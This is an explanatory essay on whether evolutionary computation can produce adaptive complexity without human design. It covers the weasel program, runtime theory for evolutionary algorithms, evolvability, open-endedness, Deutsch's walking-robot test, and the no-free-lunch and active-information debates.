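# Can Evolutionary Computation Build Adaptive Complexity Without Human Design, and Is AI Progress Itself Evolutionary?

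## What adaptive complexity is and how evolutionary computation works

Evolutionary computation is a family of computer methods that find designs by trial and selection. A program scores a collection of candidate designs, which may be circuits, neural networks or other programs. It copies the better ones with small changes, discards the rest and repeats the process with the new collection. *A Biological Perspective on Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen and Forrest, 2021) lists uses from finding recipes for growing crops to repairing software bugs.

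Evolutionary computation borrows from biology, where variation and selection produced eyes and wings without a designer. In a computer, somebody always sets up the search, so the first question is whether evolutionary search can keep producing more complex working designs by itself or whether the complexity comes from the people who set it up. The second question is whether progress in AI is itself an evolutionary search, since AI researchers also try variants of existing methods, keep the ones that score well and build on them. The answers bear on how much of that progress depends on human insight.

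The field has several roots. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s used competition between players to improve play. In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin developed evolution strategies for engineering problems. John Holland's 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, set out genetic algorithms, whose candidates are usually strings of symbols. In the early 1990s, John Koza popularised genetic programming, whose candidates are computer programs. At about the same time, other researchers began building worlds of digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory. The newest branch uses language models to write the changes to candidates.

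### Adaptive complexity

Adaptive complexity is the organisation of many parts that together perform a function, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "complex". In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the zoologist Richard Dawkins reaches a similar definition. A complex thing, in his sense, has some quality "specifiable in advance" that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce. Size and variety are not enough. Mont Blanc is enormous and contains many kinds of rock, so jumbled that no two slices match, but the rocks do not do anything together. Improbability is not enough either. If someone throws the pieces of a scrapped aeroplane into a heap, the odds against getting exactly that heap again are about as long as the odds against getting a working airliner. Any heap looks unique afterwards, but the airliner's special property, flight, can be named beforehand. Dawkins also gives the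 smaller example of a bicycle lock with 4,096 positions, all equally unlikely to come up on a random spin, of which only one opens the lock.

Twenty years earlier, the evolutionary biologist George Williams argued in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation* (1966) that biologists should call an effect a function only when they can rule out chance as the explanation, because an effect can be useful by accident. In one of his examples, which Dawkins retells in *Foxes in the Snow*, a fox that keeps running along its own track flattens the snow and makes the next trip easier. Its paws are still not adapted for flattening snow, since a fox running on snow can hardly avoid flattening it. Williams also warned against mistaking statistical regularity for organisation. The peanuts in a one-pound bag have a precise mean weight, but that doesn't make them organised. A beehive is organised because it has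 a division of labour, which a swarm of moths around a lamp lacks, as far as anyone can tell.

The psychologists Pinker and Bloom drew on both writers in *Natural Language and Natural Selection* (1990). They use "adaptive complexity" for any system of many interacting parts whose structure and arrangement suggest design for some function. Their standard example is the vertebrate eye, which has an adjustable lens, a light-sensitive layer at the focal plane and a diaphragm that responds to brightness. They also answer the objection that anyone can invent a function after the fact, for example by claiming that a lump of clay is designed to fill exactly the space it fills. They point out that biologists posit far fewer functions than there are organs, and that each function must connect by a plausible causal chain to survival and reproduction. Similarity to human tools, such as the eye's to a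 camera, provides a further check.

The complaint has less force against evolved software, because somebody specifies the function before the search begins. But cases like the fox's paws can still arise. Miikkulainen and Forrest mention evolved bug repairs that exploit a weakness in the test suite without fixing the underlying fault. Such a repair earns a full score, so a high score is not proof of adaptive complexity. Someone has to examine how the parts work or use one of the formal measures of complexity that researchers have proposed.

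In 1983 Dawkins made a much stronger claim, that Darwinian selection is the only process that can explain adaptive complexity, even in principle. People still dispute it. Nearly forty years later, the Cambridge Philosophical Society talk *Universal Darwinism* tried the claim on cases from biology, culture and machine learning and kept only a hedged version. In that version, adaptation always needs some interplay of variation and selection somewhere in a system's history, but reproducing organisms and neural networks reach it in importantly different ways.

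### The evolutionary loop

Before the program runs, a person chooses an encoding, which is the format the program uses to represent candidate solutions so that it can copy and change them. Miikkulainen and Forrest illustrate the process with strings of five binary digits, which could represent the connection strengths in a small neural network. The program creates a starting population of such strings, usually at random so that they cover a wide range of possibilities.

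Next, a program called the evaluator decodes each string and tests the result, for instance by letting the network steer a simulated robot. The fitness function turns the performance into a number. In the illustration, 00111 scores 0.1, 11100 scores 0.9 and 01010 scores 0.5. Unlike a system trained to imitate correct answers, the search can reach solutions that nobody has seen before, because it needs only an overall score and not the right move at each moment.

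Selection then drops 00111 and keeps the other two as parents. The program cuts both parents after the second digit and swaps their tails, an operation called crossover, to produce the children 11010 and 01100. Mutation may then flip a few digits. The evaluator scores the children, and the cycle repeats until some score is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

Variation operators are the rules that change a design during copying. The ones used here, crossover and random mutation, make changes without regard to whether they will help, so all the direction comes from selection. This process is often pictured as a climb on a fitness landscape, where each possible design is a place, its score is the height of the ground, and designs that differ by a small change lie next to each other. The search does well where better designs lie close to good ones, but it can get stuck on a minor peak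 from which every small step leads down. Computer searches are more likely to get stuck than natural evolution, according to Miikkulainen and Forrest, because they use small populations and strong selection. Neutral or slightly harmful changes, which can persist in a living population and later turn out useful, disappear from most of these programs almost at once.

### The weasel program

The best-known toy version of the loop comes from Dawkins, who wrote it to distinguish pure chance from selection acting on random variation. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters counting spaces. With 27 symbols to choose from, the capital letters and the space, there are 27²⁸ possible phrases of that length, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Dawkins estimated that his computer would take around 10³⁰ years to hit the phrase by typing at random and starting afresh on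 each attempt.

His program instead starts from one random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It compares every copy with the target, keeps the closest, and repeats the process with that one. After 30 generations the string was METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL. It matched the target in generation 43, and two more runs from other random strings took 64 and 41 generations. The faster of his two versions finished in 11 seconds.

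Dawkins does not give the number of copies per generation or the error rate, but a simplified version of his program shows why selection takes far fewer attempts than random typing. Suppose the program makes one copy at a time, replaces one randomly chosen character with a random symbol, and keeps the copy unless it is worse. With *k* characters still wrong, the chance that a given copy fixes one is (*k*/28) × (1/27), so the average wait is 756/*k* copies. Adding the waits from *k* = 28 to *k* = 1 gives just under 3,000 copies. The waits add because selection keeps each correct character, whereas the random typist must get all 28 right in the same attempt, so the probabilities multiply.

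This depends on a very easy fitness landscape. Each correct letter raises the score by the same amount regardless of the other letters, so the search never has to accept a lower score to reach the target phrase. If the fitness function gave credit only for the complete phrase, selection could not favor partial matches, and the search would be pure chance.

The programmer wrote the target, and Dawkins concedes that the model is misleading in this respect, since evolution has no distant goal to compare anything against. Critics claim that the target already contains the answer. The program shows that cumulative selection is vastly faster than chance, but not that a search can produce a design nobody put in.

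### Where human design enters

Human design can enter an evolutionary search in five places: the encoding, the variation operator, the fitness function or environment, the starting material, and the choice of which runs to keep and report. The weasel program and the program Dawkins wrote to improve on it are both simple enough to check against all five. The later program draws branching figures that Dawkins called biomorphs. Nine numbers, the "genes", control the angles and lengths of the branches and how many times they split. In each generation, the screen shows several mutants, and a person picks one to breed from.

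| Design input | Weasel program | Biomorph program |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | A string of exactly 28 characters, the length of the answer | Nine numbers that feed a tree-drawing rule with left-right symmetry |
| Variation operator | Random copying errors in single characters | Adds 1 to one gene, or subtracts 1 |
| Fitness function or environment | Likeness to a phrase that Dawkins typed in | Dawkins's eye and taste |
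| Starting material | Random characters | A single dot |
| Choice of runs | Three reported, all successful | One line of descent, plus a hand-picked collection |

Nearly all the design in the weasel program is in the fitness function, with a little in the fixed length of the string. The copying errors and the random start contain no information about the target phrase. All three reported runs succeeded, so there is no sign that choosing among runs contributed to the result.

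The biomorphs are harder to judge. The program has no target, but the encoding influences the results far more. Dawkins imposed symmetry partly because he hoped for animal-like shapes, and many symmetrical branching figures look like something alive. Even so, he expected trees and got insects. He lost the first ones because the program had not saved their genes, and he found it slow and difficult to breed them again even with a printed picture of every ancestor. So a person can do all the selecting in a search without foreseeing where it will go. Dawkins also selected which pictures to publish, which matters when estimating how often the program draws something striking.

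### Breeding, survival and open-ended evolution

Dawkins is clear that his biomorph program models artificial selection, in which a breeder of dogs or roses ranks the offspring by preference. In natural selection, nobody ranks the offspring, and genes get copied because the bodies carrying them survive long enough to reproduce. Most evolutionary computation is also artificial selection, because an engineer writes a fitness function to get something the engineer wants. A program does the ranking that Dawkins did by eye, but this makes little difference.

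He thought that to imitate nature properly, a programmer would have to simulate death instead of relying on human taste. The figures would live in a hostile world, ideally among evolving predators and prey, and what made a figure vulnerable would emerge from its encounters rather than from a rule in the code. He doubted that he had the skill to build such a world. Digital organisms come closer to it. When programs copy themselves in a limited memory, those that copy faster leave more descendants without anyone scoring them. People still write the instructions that make up the organisms and the rules of their world, so the human contribution moves from the fitness function to the environment and the encoding.

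Even when survival is the only criterion, evolution may stop producing anything interesting. Evolution is called open-ended if it keeps producing new or more complex adaptations without levelling off. The weasel program is not open-ended, because once all 28 letters match, no change can improve the score. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, report a talk by Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who then led a team at OpenAI working on open-endedness. Stanley described it as a tendency to keep increasing the complexity and diversity of the things a process works on, and he argued that machine-learning algorithms largely lacked it.

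Nature's advantage seems to come partly from the way its inventions become material for later ones. For example, Miikkulainen and Forrest note that many other metabolic pathways became possible once evolution had produced the citric acid cycle, the chemical process by which cells that use oxygen produce energy. Organisms also change their surroundings, which changes what selection favours next. In 2021, Miikkulainen and Forrest described open-endedness in computing as only "incipient" and attributed its rarity partly to what engineers want. An engineer who wants a particular bug fixed, for example, has little use for a search that continues after the fix.

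## Mathematical results on how fast blind search can build complexity

A search's fitness landscape largely determines how far it gets before it levels off, and for very simple searches mathematicians can calculate how long each stage takes. The simplest one they study is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one child. Like the simplified weasel program, it makes one copy at a time and keeps the copy unless it scores worse than its parent. It starts from a random string of *n* binary digits, and in each trial it flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, so that one bit changes on average. Mathematicians measure the search's speed by the expected number of trials it takes to find the best string.

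### Slopes and valleys

The easiest standard landscape is OneMax, where the score is the number of correct bits. Suppose *j* of the *n* bits are still wrong. A child is one bit better if the mutation flips one of those *j* bits and no others, which has a probability of about *j*/(e·*n*), where e ≈ 2.718. The average wait is about e·*n*/*j* trials. Adding the waits from *j* = *n* down to 1 gives roughly e·*n*·ln *n* trials, by the same kind of sum as for the weasel program. For *n* = 100 that is about 1,250 trials, whereas guessing whole strings at random would take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰.

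The estimate is a little high, because a random string starts with about half its bits correct and some mutations fix two bits at once. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) calculates the smaller terms, which lower the estimate to about 1,070. About 37% of the children are exact copies of their parent, so some of the remaining trials are wasted. Replacing those copies with children that differ from the parent cuts the main term from 2.72·*n*·ln *n* to 1.72·*n*·ln *n*, according to *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018).

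In OneMax, as in the weasel program, each correct part raises the score by itself. The parts of a working mechanism often have no benefit on their own, and the Jump function models that case. Its score rises with the number of correct bits until only *k* are wrong, then drops and stays low until all *n* are correct. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 3, a string with 97 correct bits scores well, but strings with 98 or 99 score lower than all others. From 97, the search has to flip the three wrong bits, and no others, in a single trial.

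*Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) proves bounds tight enough to calculate this case almost exactly. The expected time is about e·*n*ᵏ, here roughly 2.7 million trials, and the climb to the edge of the valley takes fewer than 2,000 of them. Each extra bit in the valley multiplies the time by roughly *n*. The search needs about 26 billion trials when *k* = 5, which a fast computer could manage, but 2.5 × 10²⁰ when *k* = 10, which would take nearly 8,000 years at a billion trials a second.

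Changing how the search mutates strings also affects its speed. If the programmer raises the mutation rate from 1/*n* to *k*/*n*, the three-bit valley takes only about 0.7 million trials, and the saving grows very quickly with *k*. But the programmer has to know the valley's width, *k*, in advance, and for wide valleys even a small error in the rate slows the search considerably. Doerr and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect this knowledge for real problems. They instead draw the mutation rate at random from a distribution in which large values are uncommon but not extremely rare. For *k* = 8, this was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard rate at every string length they tried, from 20 to 150. The programmer can therefore get part of the speed-up without knowing the particular landscape, although for any fixed *k* the time still grows as *n*ᵏ.

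Larger populations do not help by themselves, because the standard mutation-only algorithms need at least on the order of *n*ᵏ trials however many parents and children they use, as *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports. Crossover can save a factor of *n* with ordinary settings. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) lists more specialised methods that do much better. One hybrid needs time proportional to *n* for valleys up to about log *n* bits wide. It sets each bit to the majority value among several parents. This suits Jump because strings stuck at the edge of the valley can have their few errors in different places, so the majority is right at every position. If the parents had reached the same score through incompatible arrangements of parts, taking the majority would probably produce nonsense.

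A living population could in principle cross a fitness valley in several steps, with a harmful mutation first and a compensating one later. *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations* (2020) analyses populations in which mutations are very rare. These populations quickly reach a nearby fitness peak and then stay there for a time that grows exponentially with population size, because selection in a large population almost always removes a harmful mutant before the second mutation arrives. More frequent mutation would weaken this result, since harmful variants could then persist alongside the others.

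If only the complete answer scores, search time grows exponentially with the length of the string. *Dynamic Fitness Landscapes in Molecular Evolution* reports that when a population has lost a single isolated peak, its chance of rediscovering that peak within a fixed period roughly halves with every added position. The paper treats both this landscape and the opposite extreme, one smooth hill, as unrealistic. Selection can even do worse than guessing. Hwang and colleagues mention landscapes on which the (1+1) algorithm needs about *n*ⁿ trials, which is 10²⁰⁰ for *n* = 100. This happens, for example, when fitness rises toward the exact opposite of the best string, so the last step has to flip every bit at once.

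All these results assume a given fitness landscape. They show how much intermediate steps help, but experiments, such as those with Avida's digital organisms, are needed to find out whether a particular eye, circuit or program can be reached through such steps.

### Information gained per generation

Selection also has a limit that holds on every landscape. If it keeps the best 1/*q* of a population, it can increase a design's share of the population by at most a factor of *q* per generation. It therefore contributes at most log₂ *q* bits of information per generation, which is one bit for keeping the better half and two for keeping the best quarter. If selection keeps the better half each generation, a 100-bit design that starts with a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs at least 100 generations to take over.

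By the same accounting, the (1+1) algorithm is inefficient. Each trial ends in acceptance or rejection, which provides at most one bit of information, so finding a 100-bit string must take about 100 trials or more. On OneMax, the algorithm takes more than ten times that number. Late in the run, hardly any children are improvements, so the outcome of each trial is nearly certain in advance and provides little information. The limit applies only to information from selection, and a variation operator that already favours useful changes adds information of its own.

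In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay calculated how recombination affects the speed of evolution. In his model, a genome has *G* bits, fitness is the number of good bits, the population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one good bit per generation. If parents mix their genomes, it gains on the order of √*G* bits per generation, or roughly 100 for a genome of 10,000 bits.

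Both versions use the same survival rule. Mixing helps because it separates good bits from the bad ones inherited alongside them. Selection can then make many good bits slightly more common at once, and the next round of mixing combines them in ways that no parent had. Like OneMax, MacKay's model assumes that every bit contributes independently. When parts work only in combination, mixing can also break up useful combinations, so the √*G* rate does not apply to adaptive complexity in general.

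### What can evolve in polynomial time

Computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable if the time to solve it is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon exceeds the capacity of any computer. In 2009 Leslie Valiant applied this distinction to evolution in his theory of evolvability. The theory aims to determine which artifacts can evolve with given resources, as Yampolskiy explains in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018).

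Valiant treats an organism as a function that assigns an action to each situation. Fitness measures how often the organism's actions match those of an ideal function. In each generation, evolution tests a polynomial number of mutants, each in a polynomial number of situations. A class of functions is evolvable if evolution gets close to any ideal function in the class within a polynomial number of generations.

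Simple "and" rules, which call for an action when all of certain conditions hold, are evolvable in this sense when all circumstances are equally likely, but parity rules, which call for an action when an odd number of certain conditions hold, are not. Any two different parity rules agree in exactly half of all cases. A candidate that tracks all but one of the right conditions therefore scores no better than random guessing, so selection cannot favor it for being close. No efficient encoding or mutation rule avoids this problem for all parity rules, as long as selection depends only on the overall rate of agreement.

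Artem Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) describes evolvability in this sense as equivalent to a restricted form of machine learning that learns from statistics about examples. This limit applies to processes that fit Valiant's definition, which has a fixed ideal and requires guaranteed success for every member of a class. A class can fail this test even if many of its members evolve easily, and nobody has shown that useful machines or organs resemble parity rules.

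In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how long a population needs to find a gene with a new function. They modelled genes as sequences of four letters, with mutations rare enough that selection acts on them one at a time. A sequence has the function if it differs from a central sequence at no more than a set number of positions. These sequences form a broad fitness peak, and all sequences outside it are equally fit. Two random sequences differ at about three quarters of their positions, so a population outside the peak drifts towards that distance from the centre. The expected search time is polynomial in the length of the gene if the peak extends beyond that distance, but exponential if the peak is narrower, even when the population starts a few steps from the peak, because it then has to move against the drift.

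Several obvious ways to speed up the search fail. Running a polynomial number of independent searches does not help if they start far from the centre. Even exponentially many randomly scattered peaks may not be enough. Recombination reduces the search time by at most a factor proportional to the length of the gene, which makes little difference to an exponential search time.

A process that Chatterjee and colleagues call regeneration does shorten the search. Gene duplication, or something like it, keeps supplying new starting sequences that are a fixed number of mutations from the target. Most attempts drift away from the target, but the chance of going straight to it falls only as a power of the gene's length. For a gene of 1,000 letters and a single target sequence three mutations away, the chance is about one in 4.5 billion per attempt. Doubling the gene's length makes that chance only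 eight times smaller.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke argued that models can produce any search time from logarithmic to exponential, so the important question is which landscapes occur in nature. The no-free-lunch theorems don't answer that question either, since they show only that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible landscape. Wilke pointed to laboratory bacteria and digital organisms that evolved new functions, and to an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He thought the regeneration result was close to a tautology, in which evolution succeeds on landscapes that allow it to succeed.

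Wilke is right that a theorem about flat landscapes cannot show that real ones are flat, but the charge of tautology seems too strong. On the flat landscape, a single search that starts near the target still takes exponential time on average, so the speedup depends on repeated fresh starts as well as closeness. A programmer can imitate this by restarting from stored designs, but something has to supply a design already close to the target, and in an engineering project that may well be a person.

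### Uphill paths that are too long

A path can also lead uphill at every step and still be too long to finish. Hwang and colleagues mention "long path" landscapes, where a rising ridge winds through the space of strings and every shortcut needs many simultaneous changes. The (1+1) algorithm takes exponential time on some of these landscapes, even though it never has to cross a valley.

Kaznatcheev found a similar obstacle in the NK model, a standard biological model of an organism with *N* genes, where each gene's contribution to fitness depends on *K* others. With *K* = 2, finding even a local peak is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of searches for solutions that no small change can improve. Most computer scientists expect that some of these problems have no polynomial-time method. If they are right, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* implies that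 no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape with *K* = 2, however its mutation and selection work.

In 2019 Kaznatcheev published a fuller version of the argument that computational complexity constrains evolution. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a simulator for testing that claim on easy and hard landscapes. The argument is somewhat encouraging for open-ended evolution, because a population that cannot reach a peak can keep improving for an enormous time, even if its environment never changes. But the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how common hard landscapes are. A population far from any peak may also be doing well enough for practical purposes. And higher fitness need not mean more complexity, since an endless series of small adjustments to the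 same parts would fit the theorem too.

### Growth without limit

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin designed a model called metabiology, in which evolution always has something left to improve. The organism is a computer program, and each mutation is a program that takes the organism as input and outputs the next organism. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) describes the mutations as random, with a preference for short programs. A mutant replaces its parent if it better approximates Ω, the probability that a random program eventually halts. This task is closely related to naming the largest possible number with a program of a given length, and a longer program can always name a larger number. Chaitin proved that his evolving program progresses far faster than exhaustive search and not much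 more slowly than an intelligent solution would.

The model depends on a fitness test that no computer can carry out in full. Comparing two organisms requires determining which programs will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. The mutations are far more powerful than copying errors, because a single one can rewrite the entire organism. Chaitin's proof makes endless progress by random change and selection conceivable, but it doesn't show how fast a real search would be.

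Hernández-Orozco and colleagues then ask what endless growth would require of a system that a computer can run. They assume a deterministic system with infinitely many possible states. Anyone who knows the set-up (the system's rules, starting state and environment) needs only the number *t* to reconstruct the state after *t* steps. The shortest description of that state is therefore longer than the description of the set-up by little more than the digits of *t*, about 60 bits after a billion billion steps. By this measure, nearly all the complexity comes from whoever wrote the set-up. But the length of the shortest description is a poor measure of adaptive complexity, because random noise scores highest.

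For this reason they use measures such as "sophistication", which counts only the structured part of a description and so gives noise a low value. They also require more than occasional new records, since a program that only counts upwards would produce those. They use the term strong open-ended evolution for cases where complexity keeps growing without large drops, and they prove that no algorithm can then list the times at which the system is adapted to its environment.

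The proof assumes that such an algorithm exists and shows that the growth then cannot be strong. The algorithm can compute the time of the *i*-th adapted state from the number *i*, and the system's rules then give the state itself. Infinitely many values of *i* have no pattern, and for these nearly all the structure lies in the algorithm and the rules, which never change. The structured complexity must therefore keep falling back almost to a fixed level.

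This is a problem for ordinary evolutionary computation, where the evaluator is itself an algorithm. If the evaluator can always decide whether the current design is adapted, a deterministic search cannot show strong open-ended evolution in this sense. The theorem does not rule out adaptive complexity on computers. Real machines have finite memory, so they cannot run through the infinite future it describes, and it does not cover a search that takes in new information from people or the physical world. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' only example of strong growth is a version of Chaitin's model that no computer could run.

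In *Observation of Unbounded Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms is Unknowable* (2018), Eric Holloway and Robert Marks drew the related conclusion that any fixed, reliable test of complexity has a limit above which it cannot confirm that novelty is still growing. They rely on Chaitin's earlier theorem that no such test can certify arbitrarily high complexity, where a string's complexity is the length of its shortest description. If a short program could do so, it could search for the first string certified as needing a million bits to describe, and print it. The program would then describe that string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

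Holloway goes further in *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), published by Mind Matters, a site that argues for "human exceptionalism". He claims that algorithms cannot generate endless novelty and that humans are the only known source of fundamental insights. Neither claim follows from a limit on detecting complexity. The program that counts upwards produces strings of ever greater complexity in this sense, although no fixed test can certify all of them. The same limit would apply to a test of living organisms, and few people would conclude from it that nature no longer produces anything new.

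## The argument that the programmer supplies the design

Holloway claims that humans are the only known source of fundamental insights. In related arguments about evolutionary search, the programmer gets credit for whatever the search produces, but a programmer can supply three different things. The first is a goal, which determines what counts as success. The second is a solution, in which case the programmer already has the design and the search only recovers it. The third is a searchable space, which means the programmer chooses an encoding and a fitness function that let small changes lead step by step to something good, without knowing what that will be. Dawkins supplied all three in the weasel program. In engineering the programmer nearly always supplies a goal, so the dispute is about the other two.

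### Deutsch's walking robot

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, accepts that biological evolution creates knowledge, but in chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he doubts that any computer program has yet done the same. He uses "knowledge" broadly to mean information that, once it exists in a suitable environment, tends to keep itself in existence, which includes the information in genes.

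His example is a graduate student who wants to build a robot that walks better than earlier ones. The student designs the legs, motors and sensors, borrowing from previous robots and from animals. The student then breaks walking into smaller problems and writes a subroutine for each. One subroutine might handle turning by any angle, so that the rest of the program can call it. The subroutines form a language specialised for describing ways to walk. In that language "walk forwards and stop if you hit an obstacle" is a very short program, although it expands into many machine instructions. The student uses the evolutionary algorithm only after all this. It makes random variants of the short program, runs each through simulated tests that the student wrote, keeps the best and repeats this thousands of times, until the robot walks quite well.

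Deutsch grants that variation and selection took place but doubts that they created any knowledge, because the student's creativity is a more obvious explanation of the result. Even the student cannot tell how much of the knowledge came from each source, since the subroutines contain general truths about geometry and mechanics that may apply to situations the student never considered. Deutsch also observes that such programs seem to stop improving once they reach the intended aim, as they would if all the knowledge had come from the programmer. He concedes that this isn't conclusive, because natural evolution gets stuck too. Kagach, in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, a reader's guide to Deutsch's book, states outright that the programmers create the knowledge, while Deutsch claims only that nobody has ruled this out.

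To rule out the programmer as the source of the design, Deutsch proposes removing the student who does the programming. The experimenter takes a robot that is already in use and happens to be able to walk, and replaces its program with random numbers. For mutations, the experimenter uses the kinds of error that the robot's processor makes anyway, but can set their rate. The experimenter then simulates variation and selection in the usual way for as long as desired. If the robot ever walks better than it originally did, Deutsch will admit that he was mistaken, and if it keeps improving after that, "very much mistaken".

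The test removes the specialised encoding, the tailored variation operator and the helpful starting material. It keeps the robot's body and, apparently, a human-written score for walking, so Deutsch does not object to a programmer who supplies only a goal.

Success in Deutsch's test would be strong evidence against him, but failure would mean little. Nearly all random programs would leave the robot motionless, and so would nearly all their neighbours, so selection would have no differences to act on. Mathematical results on such flat landscapes predict hopelessly long searches, whatever evolution can do elsewhere. In nature, the genetic code had been in place for billions of years by the time legs appeared. Deutsch wants the language to evolve along with the walking, as he thinks the early genetic code evolved along with the first organisms, so passing his test would also require something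 like the origin of the code. The pass mark is also high. A robot that got from random numbers to a clumsy crawl would contain information about moving that nobody wrote, even if the engineers' program still beat it.

A fairer control would keep the student's language but remove selection. If programs generated at random in that language walk about as well as the evolved ones after the same number of trials, the language accounts for their success. If the evolved programs walk far better, selection contributed something, although the student may still deserve credit for designing a language in which selection could succeed.

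No published experiment seems to meet all of Deutsch's conditions. GenProg evolves repairs to ordinary software, written in languages not designed for evolution, but it starts from a program that already nearly works. Adrian Thompson came closer in the 1990s by evolving circuits from random settings on a commercial chip, but he was not trying to beat a design already in use.

In the podcast episode *Knowledge vs. Simul-Knowledge*, the presenter argues that the walking robot's program meets Deutsch's own definition of knowledge, adapted information that causes itself to persist, unless Deutsch adds criteria he hasn't stated. This seems right about the finished program, since the experimenter keeps it because it works. But it doesn't settle whether the student or the search created the information, which is the question that matters here.

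### The no-free-lunch theorems

Deutsch's argument depends on what a particular programmer put in. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published results that seem to support a more general conclusion, that no search can succeed unless somebody fits it to the problem. They consider a finite set of designs, a finite set of possible scores, and every fitness function *f* that assigns a score to each design. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be any two search algorithms that never test the same design twice, and let *d* be any sequence of scores that a search might see in its first *m* tests. Then

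Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over all the functions *f*. Averaged over every possible landscape, the two algorithms see the same scores equally often, so a sophisticated evolutionary algorithm does no better than blind guessing. A second theorem extends the result to landscapes that change over time.

To see why, suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, each either good or bad, which gives eight possible landscapes. If a search tests A and finds that it is good, four landscapes remain, and B and C are each good in two of them. The same is true if A is bad. No rule for choosing the next design can help, because A's score carries no information about the others. Averaging over all landscapes is equivalent to giving each design a score independently at random.

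Jeavons (2022), in *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms*, recalls that early researchers sometimes assumed evolutionary algorithms would beat blind search across all problems. The no-free-lunch theorem disproved this assumption. He still considers the theorem a useful corrective, but notes that people dispute whether an average that includes extremely bizarre fitness functions is relevant.

They have good reason to dispute it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, so if each string scores 0 or 1, there are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ possible landscapes. A typical one has no pattern, so writing it down means listing every score, which takes about 10³⁰ binary digits. Evaluators that fit in a million binary digits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ landscapes, a vanishingly small share of the total. Every fitness function ever programmed belongs to a similarly tiny minority of patterned landscapes,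 and the theorem's average is taken almost entirely over landscapes without any pattern.

A landscape can have a pattern and still be hard to search. The Jump function, with its wide valley, takes only a few lines to program, and so does a function that rewards only one exact string. Jeavons also cites an "almost no free lunch" theorem of 2002, which sharpened the earlier result. Thomas Jansen, who helped to prove it, summarises it as showing that good performance on some problems implies bad performance on many others. The match between search and landscape therefore matters, but the theorems don't cover who or what has to provide it.

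### Active information

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, proposed a way to measure how much that match contributes. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. Most biologists reject this view. Dembski had already used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue for intelligent design in a 2002 book.

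Let *p* be the probability that a blind search finds the target and *q* the probability that the search in question finds it. The difficulty of the problem is −log₂ *p*, which they call endogenous information. The difficulty that remains for the actual search is −log₂ *q*. The difference is the active information:

active information = log₂(*q*/*p*).

In the weasel program, a random phrase has a 27⁻²⁸ chance of being right, so the endogenous information is 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. The program practically always succeeds, so *q* is about 1 and the active information is also about 133 bits. If the blind search gets 3,000 guesses, roughly what the simplified version of the program needs, the active information falls to about 122 bits. Dembski and Marks conclude that a successful search works because of information that somebody built into it.

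This is a fair description of the weasel program, and Dawkins said much the same. But a version that gives credit only for the complete phrase contains the same 28 characters and has active information of about zero, because it does no better than blind search. The formula evidently measures how much the fitness landscape helps the search, rather than how much of the answer the programmer put in.

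Jeavons likewise thinks the separate credit for each letter matters more than the built-in phrase. He imagines instead scoring the whole line on how plausible it would be as a remark by Hamlet about clouds and weasels. Most strings would then score zero, and a near miss such as "YONDER CLOUD ALMOST IN CAMEL" has no obvious small improvement.

The formula also doesn't identify the source of the help. Suppose a raindrop lands at random in a valley of one square kilometre and runs down to an outlet of one square centimetre. The chance that it lands directly on the outlet is one in ten billion, yet nearly every drop gets there. By the formula, this is about 33 bits of active information, and all of it comes from gravity and the shape of the ground.

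The mathematician Olle Häggström made the corresponding argument about biology in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007), which answers Dembski's earlier book. If real fitness landscapes were typical of those the no-free-lunch theorems average over, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence. Real offspring carry mutations and usually survive, so real landscapes are very different from the typical ones. Similar genomes tend to have similar fitness because of ordinary regularities in chemistry and physics, and selection can exploit those regularities whether or not anyone arranged them. Häggström also objects more broadly that treating all possibilities as equally likely is an assumption about the world that needs evidence.

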